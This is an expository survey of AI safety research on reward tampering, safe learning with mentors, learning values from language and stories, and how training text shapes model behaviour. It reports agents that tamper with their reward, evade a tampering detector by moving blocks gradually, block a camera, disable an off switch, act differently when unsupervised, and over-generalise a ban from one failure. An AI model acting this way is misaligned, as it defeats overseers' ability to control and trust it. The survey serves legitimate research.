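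| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner with rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling. An agent that doesn't plan ahead won't go looking for the blocks, but it will push them if it comes across them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, decoupling brought the rate down to that of an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks, which presumably knocked into them by accident.

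The detector caught every new case of tampering by an ordinary learner. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Each result averages only two training runs. The supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so its approval was far more accurate than a person's might be. In another task, where the supervisor had also learned to disapprove of tampering, approval agents tampered in 1–3% of episodes with or without decoupling. The clearest comparison comes from 1,000 small random problems that Uesato and colleagues built to satisfy their assumption. With policy gradients, decoupled approval succeeded in all of them and ordinary approval in 35%.

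The two actions can become correlated during learning, because both come from the current policy, which keeps changing. When the policy favours the button, the robot both presses it and asks about it more often, so inflated scores coincide with questions about the button. Policy gradients aren't affected, but Q-learning needs a correction that gives more weight to answers to unlikely questions. In a problem with the same numbers as the button example, Q-learning preferred the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction and in 15 of 100 without it.

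The main assumption fails if an action raises only its own scores. Suppose the robot can talk its supervisor into loving flattery, and this adds 10 to answers about flattery and nothing to answers about cleaning. If it flatters half the time, flattery scores 5 on average and cleaning scores 1. If it flatters less than one time in ten, cleaning scores higher and flattery becomes rarer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantees could still hold in such cases if these actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to others. They also note that people may find it harder to judge actions they never see carried out.

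### Related work up to 2026

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between an agent that alters the program that computes its reward and one that alters the information that program receives, for instance by covering a camera. The paper proposes separate remedies for the two, so preventing one kind of tampering may not prevent the other.

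*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses "decouple" in another sense, to mean that the agent improves its policy on different runs from those used to update its reward function. This separates two stages of training, but it doesn't make the agent ask about actions it hasn't taken.

Like decoupled approval, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the learner short-sighted. It trains an agent only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this judgement on how the action turned out. In one test, an agent earns a reward for moving a block to a goal in view of a camera. An ordinary learner blocks the camera and then collects the reward twice. The short-sighted agent doesn't, because blocking the camera would bring extra reward only later.

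Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of its current behavior, which decoupled approval is meant to address. They warn that an agent trained this way won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't understand, and they don't recommend the method for present-day systems.

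People's judgements can also go wrong without any tampering by the agent. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how good qualities can become entangled with unwanted ones in language models trained on human feedback. If a model's better answers also tend to promote a certain brand, people who prefer those answers may teach it to promote the brand. Asking them about another answer wouldn't help if they misjudged it in the same way.

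## Asking before entering a state that cannot be left

The robot that collected reports about the shower could wander through every room because it could leave each one. Most guarantees about learning machines similarly assume that actions have no lasting effects, that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone returns it to the start after each attempt. The agent can then try everything and keep doing what works.

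Even the usual goal of low average regret assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent whose regret grows with √T, where T is the number of rounds, can make about 1,000 serious mistakes in a million rounds and still meet this goal, because its average regret per round falls towards zero. A forager could accept this many mistakes if each caused a stomach ache, but not if one could kill her.

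### Survival multiplies

If each meal leaves the forager a 99.9% chance of survival, her chance of surviving 1,000 meals is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, because she has to survive every one. To raise that chance to 99%, she would have to cut the risk per meal from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make this product the agent's goal. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus its own. If the mentor has a 99% chance of surviving and the agent has a 90% chance, the regret is 0.09. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as T grows, along with the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help. This is possible only because the agent knows T in advance. The larger T is,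 the more cautious the agent is from the start.

The mentor answers by naming an action, never a reward. If the forager asks about the white mushroom, he says "leave it" without saying how bad eating it would be. He can therefore keep her alive even if he has always avoided white mushrooms without knowing why. But she doesn't learn how much danger she avoided, and she can't observe it either, because she could survive a meal without learning whether its risk of killing her was one in ten or one in a million.

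His answer would help her only once if she couldn't apply it to similar mushrooms. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of surviving action a in situation x, m(x) is what the mentor would do in x, and L sets how quickly advice loses its value with distance. If L is 0.01 and two mushrooms are 0.1 apart on the agent's scale, applying the advice about one to the other changes the chance of survival by at most 0.001.

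### Why occasional advice can fail

Similarity alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that in some worlds the mentor is certain to survive but the agent almost certainly won't.

Suppose that mushrooms vary in colour on a scale from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 narrow bands. Within each band, either boiling or drying makes them completely safe, and the other method leaves a small risk that is greatest in the middle of the band and falls to zero at its edges. Advice about one band therefore doesn't show which method is safe in the next, although the similarity assumption still holds. If L is 1, the wrong method carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000.

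If the agent prepares a million mushrooms and asks 1,000 questions, it still has to guess in at least 9,000 bands, and it guesses wrongly in about half of them. It then makes about 450,000 wrong choices and has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving them all, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

The example works only if there are neither too few bands nor too many. With only a few, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, the greatest risk in any band would be so small that an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of survival.

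### When asking is enough

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a family simple enough to learn. An example is the family of policies of the form "eat any mushroom shorter than h", with one policy for each height h.

The VC dimension, a standard measure of a family's complexity, is the largest number of situations for which the family contains a policy for every combination of answers. For the height rule it is 1, because under no policy of this form does the agent eat a taller mushroom and leave a shorter one. In the example with coloured bands it is 10,000, and the general proof adds more bands as T grows. Plaut and colleagues require a finite VC dimension and enough randomness in the situations that nobody can choose each one to make the agent err.

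If somebody can, they require a finite Littlestone dimension instead. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the family is always right. It is infinite for the height rule, because an adversary can keep presenting heights between those the agent already knows about.

Under either condition, the following algorithm works:

1. Make a finite list of policies that approximates the whole family, and give them equal weight.
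2. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see what action it proposes.
4. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If it isn't similar enough, ask him, do what he says and remember his answer.
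5. If it is similar enough, take the proposed action.

If a policy would have the forager eat the white mushroom, she thinks of the most similar mushroom that the mentor told her to eat. If that one was brown and had no ring, she asks the mentor before eating.

The second and third steps limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the fourth limits the harm when it does. For instance, if the agent makes 100 mistakes and each lowers its chance of survival by at most 0.0001, together they lower it by at most about 1%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, when situations differ in only one feature, the theorem gives a regret of order 0.01 over a million rounds, with the agent asking questions in about 10% of them.

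Plaut and colleagues also prove that these conditions on the family aren't enough without some assumption like local generalization. If a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal no matter how similar the situations were, the agent would have to avoid every mistake.

### From staying alive to doing well

A forager who never eats anything unfamiliar may avoid poison but go hungry. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that must also collect reward, in worlds where actions have permanent effects.

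Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two unmarked actions, one leading to Heaven, where reward is always high, and the other to Hell, where it is always low. Without help, no agent can be sure of choosing correctly. Some definitions of regret miss this failure because they compare the agent's action only with others available in its current state. Under those definitions, an agent in Hell appears to be doing as well as possible, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same start, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven receives about 1 less reward than the mentor in every round.

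The agent still learns only from the mentor's actions. Its algorithm is much like the earlier one, and the proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the first theory also does well in this one. The proof treats drifting from where the mentor would have gone as a catastrophe. This works because the agent never observes the chances of survival, so its guarantee covers every pattern of danger that fits the similarity assumption, including one that measures drift. The reward it loses over T rounds is at most T + 1 times its regret in the first theory, when that regret is measured by adding up risks instead of multiplying chances of survival. If that regret is 0.01 over a million rounds, the agent loses at most about 10,000 out of a possible million.

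Earlier results by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, both from 2019, covered only finitely many states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. The new theorem allows infinitely many. Kosoy's agent had the advantage that it could eventually outperform a mentor who took only safe actions and had some chance of taking the best one.

The new result requires the agent to ask many questions. If situations differ in n features, the share of T rounds in which the agent asks is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, this share falls to 10% after 10,000 rounds with one feature, and after 10^22 rounds with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it asks so often and partly because it needs a perfect measure of how far the present situation is from earlier ones.

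That measure also has to reflect danger. The paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on width alone would mislead the agent, and a suitable measure would have to place the two spots far apart.

### An agent that fears novelty

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use a general suspicion of new events instead of a measure of distance. Their agent is an idealised Bayesian learner. It first gives some probability to every environment a computer program could generate, with more for environments that shorter programs can generate, and then revises these probabilities with experience.

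True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers have the agent treat a reward of −L as possible. Once the agent is getting rewards near 1, it has little to gain from a change and a great deal to lose. Suppose its best plan has a probability q of bringing a reward of −L forever, and otherwise brings a reward of 1 forever. The plan's average reward per step is then 1 − (L + 1)q. The agent lets a mentor choose the next action whenever the value of its best plan is −1 or less. This happens once q reaches 2% if L is 99, or 0.2% if L is 999.

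The agent suspects that a new event may bring disaster because some of the programs it considers match everything it has seen so far, but give a reward of −L forever once that event occurs. Its experience can't rule out these programs until the event happens. The easier the event is to describe, the shorter such a program can be, and the more probability the agent assigns to the program.

Their safety theorem follows from this. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event, and let C be a constant. If L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent's own plans will never cause the event before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in K doubles the L required, so 20 more bits require an L about a million times as large.

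The agent also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor to learn what is worth doing. At step t it does this with probability t^(−1/3), for a period that slowly lengthens. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does at least nearly as well as the best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The share of time under a mentor approaches zero, but slowly. If the agent values each step's reward 1% less than the one before, their formulas imply that a mentor is in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion.

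This guarantee compares the agent with its mentors starting from the agent's current state, so an agent already in Hell could still satisfy it. Only the safety theorem keeps the agent out of Hell, and it covers only events that are simple to describe and that no mentor causes. The regret in Plaut and colleagues' later paper does count the loss from entering Hell, but their agent needs a measure of similarity and a known family of policies, and it has no way to improve on its mentor. The Golden Handcuffs agent needs neither, and it can surpass its mentors because it sees rewards and makes its own plans. But it must assign the true environment a nonzero probability from the start, and no computer can run it exactly.

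Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. If no mentor has ever tried a certain cure, the agent may never try it either. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who took over the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor. They report no experiments, so we don't yet know whether any L would make a practical agent safe without making it nearly useless.

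### Asking about imagined states

All these mentors answer questions only about the agent's present situation. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had an agent ask about situations it wasn't in, much as the forager can describe a mushroom to an elder back at camp.

Their method, ReQueST, first uses records of earlier behaviour to train a model of how situations change. With this model it invents short sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, which stand for fixed rewards. The agent then plans with the predicted rewards. ReQueST looks for four kinds of sequence to ask about:

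- ones on which the networks disagree most, since a label is likely to change their predictions
- ones with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal that the agent has mistaken something bad or useless for something good
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger that the agent would rarely meet
- ones least like anything the person has already labelled

Each sequence also gets a score for realism, since a person can't usefully judge a scene that makes no sense. The designers choose how heavily to weight realism.

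In the main safety test, an agent had to reach a goal in a square area that also contained a trap. It trained from a corner far from the trap, but in the test it started from the opposite corner, near the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that limited questions to places the agent visited during training. Those methods didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without entering any of them, and its agent never entered one in the test.

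The imagined sequences also exposed a mistake before it could do harm. The initial examples led from the starting corner up and to the right, towards the goal. The networks trained on these examples predicted that going further in the same direction, past the goal, would be even better. ReQueST therefore generated queries about places in the far corner, and the answers showed that those places weren't good.

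Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favour imagined queries. They wrote the model of movement by hand, gave realism no weight, and let ReQueST ask about any point in the square. A program that knew the true rewards answered the queries, and the results cover three runs. When they tested the agents starting from the original corner, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

Another experiment used a car-racing game in which the agent saw only images. People couldn't understand sequences that were invented freely, so the queries were kept close to realistic driving. ReQueST still did better than the two methods that asked only about real driving. Leaving out the queries with the lowest predicted reward reduced its performance most, because the car seldom left the road unless the method searched for such cases.

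Training the model can itself be dangerous. In these experiments, the model learned from random behaviour, which could take a real agent into the states it was supposed to avoid. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

### Teaching fear in advance

Sanchez and colleagues trained an agent to avoid the fatal place in Sidewalk. The agent never asks questions, because a teacher supplies examples of the danger beforehand. The penalty depends on a network with a memory, which compares each three-step example with the agent's last three views.

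When the network compared single images instead of sequences, the agent lasted only 61 steps on average, about half as long as with no fear. It lost a little reward almost all the time, so it could best limit its losses by ending the run quickly, by entering the fatal place. With sequences, the network can distinguish walking towards a road from standing near one, so the penalty can stop once the agent turns away.

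The degree of resemblance needed to trigger the penalty also mattered. Sanchez and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.25 to 0.95. Looser thresholds helped the agent survive, but with a strict one it lasted only 108 steps, slightly fewer than with no fear. They compare the loosest thresholds to an anxiety disorder in which people fear too many things. The best reward recorded with the three-step method was only 0.082, while a method that started from a known good policy averaged 0.77.

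Their theory multiplies the value of a lesson by the reliability of its source. In the experiments they set reliability to 1, as if the agent were a small child who believed whatever its parent said. The results therefore can't show how such an agent would respond to a parent who was wrong.

### When the mentor is wrong

| Method | Who must know about the danger | Who must think to ask | If the adviser is wrong |
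|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in unfamiliar situations (Plaut and colleagues) | A mentor, who needs to know only what to do | The agent, when nothing similar supports its choice | The agent copies the mistake and extends it to similar situations |
| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Mentors, who need to know only a safe action | The agent, when its best plan looks risky, and at random | The mentor may cause the disaster, or show the agent that the event is possible |
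| ReQueST (Reddy and colleagues) | A person who can recognise danger in an imagined scene | The agent, which invents the scene | The networks learn a false reward, but the person may notice before the agent acts |
| Fear conditioning (Sanchez and colleagues) | A teacher who has examples of it | Nobody, because the teacher gives the examples beforehand | The agent fears the wrong thing or misses the danger |

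Suppose the forager's mentor believes that a deadly mushroom is safe. If she follows him and dies, her regret in the first theory is zero, because he would have died too. Plaut and colleagues therefore want a mentor who is almost always safe, and think it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can provide such a mentor.

The agent in Golden Handcuffs can use several mentors. It needs only one good mentor, consulted often enough, to perform well, but it is safe only if all of them avoid disaster, since any of them may take control. Adding mentors can therefore make the agent both more capable and less safe. If a mentor causes a disaster and the agent survives, the agent can at least learn from the rewards that follow.

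The opposite mistake is a false warning. If the mentor always leaves a harmless mushroom alone, the first kind of agent learns to do the same and incurs no regret, however good the mushroom is. Golden Handcuffs may also never try it, because eating that mushroom is a simple event that no mentor has caused. Both agents keep the mentor's unnecessary caution, as a camp does when nobody tests its elder's warnings.

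ReQueST gives people a better chance of noticing an error, because they can see what the networks score highest and lowest before the agent acts. But asking the same mistaken person again won't correct a false label.

An agent can also fail to ask a mentor who knows the answer. If the forager compares mushrooms only by colour and size, and a deadly one matches an edible one in both, she will think the mentor's earlier advice covers the deadly one. She will eat it without asking him, although he could have told her to look for the ring around the stem.

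## Teaching a learner through sentences, stories and written warnings

When the forager's mentor says "leave it", he tells her what to do with the mushroom in her hand. He could instead tell her what makes mushrooms dangerous, which she could apply to mushrooms he has never seen. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), which also uses mushroom foraging as its example, works out how a learner can turn either kind of sentence into an estimate of reward.

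### Instructions and descriptions

In their model, a mushroom's reward is the sum of the values of its features, such as its colour and markings. A speaker who knows these values looks at one patch of mushrooms and says one sentence to a listener. The listener then picks one mushroom from that patch and one from each of several later patches, which the speaker can't see. If H is the total number of patches, the speaker judges a sentence by the average reward it will bring:

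usefulness = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward in a later patch

Suppose mushrooms are green, red or brown, and either spotted or plain. Being green is worth 1, having spots is worth −2, and nothing else matters. Each patch contains three of the six kinds, and this one has plain green, plain red and plain brown mushrooms. An elder can give an instruction, such as "take the plain green one", or a description, such as "spots are bad, worth −2".

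A listener who takes the instruction literally picks the plain green mushroom if there is one, and otherwise picks at random. She scores 1 in this patch but averages 0 in later ones, because half of them have no plain green mushroom and a random pick in those patches averages −1. A listener who hears the description avoids spots and picks at random among the plain mushrooms. She averages only 0.33 in this patch, but about 0.23 in each later one.

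| Number of patches | Total reward after the instruction | Total reward after the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.43 |

The instruction doesn't carry over to the next patch because it names an action that may not be available there. The description gives the value of a feature, so the listener can use it to judge a spotted red mushroom that no one has mentioned.

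Sumers and colleagues simulated this with nine kinds of mushroom and all 84 possible patches of three. Instructions worked best when the listener had only one choice to make, and descriptions worked better when she had many. In one case, the simulated speaker began by pointing out the best mushroom in view. When the listener had more patches to come, the speaker described blue mushrooms as bad, and when she had still more, it described green ones as good, although the present patch had none.

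### Working out why the speaker said it

A listener can learn more from a sentence by considering why the speaker chose it. In the model, the speaker says a sentence with probability proportional to e^(β × usefulness), where a larger β means he chooses the most useful sentence more consistently. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to sets of feature values that would have made him likely to say what he said.

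Such a listener learns from "Take the plain green one" that green is better than red and brown. If the elder was thinking only of this patch, she learns nothing about spots, because no mushroom here has any. If he was thinking of later patches too, he probably meant that plain green mushrooms are generally a good choice. Whether he gives an instruction or a description is a clue to which he meant. If β is 3 and he has only these two sentences to choose from, he will give the instruction 88% of the time when he has one patch in mind, and the description 61% of the time when he has ten in mind.

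Assuming too much about the speaker is risky. In simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, listeners who assumed the speaker was thinking ahead when he was thinking only of the present patch did worse than listeners who took him literally.

To test the model on people, Sumers and colleagues had participants act as foraging guides. Each participant advised 28 tourists by choosing sentences from a menu, and could see whether each tourist would visit zero, one or three further patches. The 99 people who passed the comprehension and attention checks gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They favoured instructions for tourists with no further patches to visit and descriptions for the others.

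A literal listener who followed this advice would have earned 0.79 per later patch, and a listener who inferred both the feature values and how far ahead the guide was thinking would have earned 0.94. The best possible average was 1.75. The researchers also gave the advice to a program that learned by trial and error. Over 25 choices, its regret was 12.14 without advice, 10.23 with literal advice and 9.55 with the inferred values. The values inferred from one sentence cut regret by about a fifth, but the program already knew what every word meant and no guide had a reason to lie.

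A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward, as the model assumes, should exaggerate whenever this leads to better choices, like the parent who exaggerates the danger of a pond. But the participants who acted as guides regularly chose a true description over an exaggerated one that would have earned the tourist more. A listener who can count on this honesty can draw stronger conclusions from what they say, including their warnings.

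### Values from stories

Few people have written down the value of every feature of a situation, but people have told many stories. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) hypothesize that a machine able to read and understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values. Stories also fit the theory of corrupt rewards, since a learner can hear about the same situation from many sources.

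They had built something much more modest, which they called preliminary. Georgia Tech's announcement of the work (2016) describes a system named Quixote that learns acceptable sequences of events from stories. Slashdot's *Robots Could Learn Human Values By Reading Stories, Research Suggests* (2016) quotes Riedl as saying that the system runs thousands of simulations and earns a reward whenever it does something similar to what happens in a story. For example, a robot that has to fetch mushrooms quickly might snatch them from someone's basket. But if people in stories about foraging look for mushrooms and pick them, the robot would earn more reward by doing the same.

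Rewarding a robot for copying the events in a story works badly when the story is a warning. If a character eats a white mushroom and dies, the robot would eat one too. Somebody therefore has to choose stories in which people behave well, or mark which characters to copy. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used a dataset made from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's feature that contrasts a badly behaved boy with a well-behaved one.

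*Story Shaping* (2023) describes a later system in which an agent rewards itself for encountering the objects and places in a story and for performing the actions described in it. The stories changed the agent's behaviour enough for people to notice, and it still completed its tasks. This is good evidence that a story can influence how a machine performs a task, but much weaker evidence for the original hypothesis, because an agent can match the events of a story without learning why the characters acted as they did.

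### Which sources a language model trusts

Language models learn mostly from text, by learning to predict the next word. Much of what people write is false, so a model would benefit from learning which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn this without being designed to, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

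They used questions and answers about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Two sources supplied definitions of these strings, and each source had its own tag, also a random string. The experiment had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions from both sources, and separately on questions and answers about the same strings. The answers always fitted the reliable source's definitions. If that source had defined xyz as Cleopatra, then xyz was a queen. The answers never fitted the unreliable source's definitions.
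2. The model trained on new definitions from both sources, with no questions or answers. The researchers then asked it questions about the new strings, counting both sources' definitions as correct.

The model answered better when the definition had come from the reliable source. Neither tag meant anything before the experiment, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect, averaged over 20 runs, small but significant. The model had learned to predict both sources' definitions about equally well, but it made less use of the unreliable source's definitions when answering questions.

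The tag made no difference when each source was right half the time. But when the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the other only 5%, the model used the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones, even though the training answers contradicted those false definitions. People can make the same mistake when they judge a claim by its source's reputation.

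When the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did best on definitions with a new, third tag. This complicates the idea that the model had learned to rely on the good source. The researchers don't know why it happened, but the first stage may have taught the model to discount one source more than to rely on the other.

The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters (their adjustable numbers) and grew with size. It also appeared weakly in a small model trained from scratch, and in a network that classified images. After the first stage, a definition from the reliable source changed the parameters in a direction more like that of the matching answers, which may explain the effect. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete and their datasets toy examples. They also warn that a conspiracy theory could come to look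 reliable if enough other text agrees with it.

If a model has learned to trust a marker, anyone able to write that marker could use it to deceive the model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained with rewards to accept statements that carry a certain tag in a user's prompt. The test used false claims from public datasets, such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan", which one of the original models had rejected without the tag. After training, models from three families accepted between 74% and 100% of them.

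### Text that describes what it warns against

A warning usually has to mention the thing it warns against, and a model that learns by predicting text might absorb the mention without the warning. In a small side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model made more use of statements like "xyz is Cleopatra" than ones like "xyz is not Cleopatra" when asked for a name, but not when asked what country the person had lived in.

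*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests stronger labels. The researchers trained models on documents containing false facts, some of which opened with a notice that the document was false or a longer preamble identifying the false parts. These labels weakened the models' belief only when the facts were egregiously false. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised the notice, but they still absorbed much of the content during training. They did not absorb it when the researchers also trained them to treat the false facts as a pretence. A model may therefore need practice in rejecting a claim, because labelling it is often not enough.

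*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the possibility that text predicting that AI will misbehave could lead a model to misbehave. It cites a finding that training models on documents about reward hacking (earning a high score in ways the designers didn't intend) makes them do it more.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' score on a measure of misbehaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

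Designers could remove the gloomy text, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that this might make models less capable, especially at helping with safety research, just as a forager who has never heard of poisonous mushrooms is unlikely to be much help in identifying them. The paper suggests training a separate, more closely guarded model for that research. Tice and colleagues' result suggests that adding descriptions of good behaviour may achieve much of the same effect without removing anything.

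Other evidence suggests that models do learn what a text implies about the conduct it describes. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments on models that had learned to cheat for reward and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Training on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad removed the wider misbehaviour. The models had apparently learned from ordinary text that cheats are bad in other ways too, and then behaved like the bad characters they had read about. If so, a warning that only a villain would do something could lead a learner that does it anyway to misbehave more widely. Researchers could test how much the warning itself contributes by training one model on plain descriptions of some misconduct and another on warnings against it.

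### Rules that agents write for themselves

An agent built on a language model can also write its own warnings and read them later. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), an agent made three attempts at a task, planning all its moves in advance each time. Afterwards, it saw the total reward for each attempt and a warning for every dangerous step, but no explanation. It then wrote up to ten rules and tried again, for three rounds. The model never changed and remembered nothing between attempts, so it was in effect a newcomer each time, with only the rules to go by.

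In one task, a box blocks the shortest way to the goal, and pushing it down traps it permanently in a corner. The agent concluded from the warnings that, for squares with boxes, "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe". This is more useful than "avoid boxes", which would also have ruled out the safe route.

The table gives the median score over three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the designers' own measure, which the agent couldn't see. In the middle column, agents wrote rules in the same way but without danger warnings.

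| What the agent should avoid | Rules from danger warnings | Rules from reward alone | No new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapping the box | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Disabling its off switch | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Stepping on a forbidden tile when the supervisor is away | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Going round a race track the wrong way | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Picking up an item that makes its later moves random | 44 | 44 | −4 |

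Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. The race track results strongly support this, but in the last task the same kind of reflection helped as much as danger warnings did. The comparison is also flawed because agents in the middle column read "No safety warnings" after every attempt, including the dangerous ones. They were reflecting on false reassurance as well as reward, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

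The method worked fairly well despite false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, the average score fell by only 15%, apparently because the agents looked for warnings that recurred across attempts. The loss ranged from nothing in two tasks to 59% in the one with the absent supervisor. Gallego suspects that missed dangers would do more harm than false alarms. The rules also cover only dangers that some agent has already encountered, so the first warning about something deadly, such as a poisonous mushroom, would have to come from somebody else.

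### When one failure becomes a ban

A written rule can also cover far more than the evidence behind it. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 new text games whose rules players have to discover. In one of them, GemForge, players combine ingredients and gems to make more valuable gems. One agent used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each game. The agent combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its instructions for the fifth game then prohibited combining gems of the second or third tier, which ruled out combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked.

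A single failure justifies much less than this. If the agent initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for such combinations, then after one failure the next one still has a one in three chance of working. If a failed attempt only wastes two gems, the agent should keep trying. If it could kill someone, a ban on everything similar might be sensible, but the note should still record that the ban is based on one case.

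The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 over the five games, so it had stopped improving before the ban appeared. Li and colleagues say the case doesn't prove that summarising experience into rules makes agents worse in general. Their other results are mixed. With Kimi K3, agents that kept complete records of earlier games reached a slightly higher peak score than those using EvoTest (63.3 against 62.4), but with Claude Opus 5, EvoTest did better (66.1 against 60.9). Averaged over three models, complete records gave the best average score and the most improvement, while another method that writes down lessons gave the highest peak.

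Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the events behind it, so an agent can revise the rule when new evidence arrives. The forager's companion does this when he says his brother ate the mushroom and died, not just that it is poisonous. Without such a link, a false ban may go untested indefinitely, like the elder's false warnings.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, use failures to train the model itself. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the agent tries some alternatives and sees what happens, such as an error message after it enters an invalid date. In one version, it then explains why the expert's choice was better and trains on the explanation. The method beat plain imitation in eight environments without rewards. The agent has to make the mistakes first, which is harmless on a practice website, but the method can't work when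 a mistake would be fatal, such as eating a deadly mushroom.

### What reward can't introduce

Training by reward has almost the opposite limitation, because it can reinforce the right action only after that action has succeeded. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied small models in a puzzle world where a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. A few chests have a changed lock that only a hammer can open. If 5% of locks have changed, the chance that a particular chest has a changed lock rises to 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. After the second failure, the hammer is the better choice.

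Models that had seen enough games with the hammer chose it 56% of the time after two failures, and reward training raised this to 77%. But when the hammer appeared in at most one in 232 such decisions in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned to use it. Reward training even cut the model's small chance of trying the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the choice of the key.

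This happens because the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. The model can therefore learn to use the hammer from a group only if at least one attempt in it uses the hammer and succeeds. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had a 50% chance of learning when they expected about 35 such groups in total, and a 90% chance when they expected about 80. Changing the training method moved these thresholds. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

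The runs that learned at all usually learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, but its chance of choosing that tool there still rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned, in general, to try the other tool when the usual one keeps failing.

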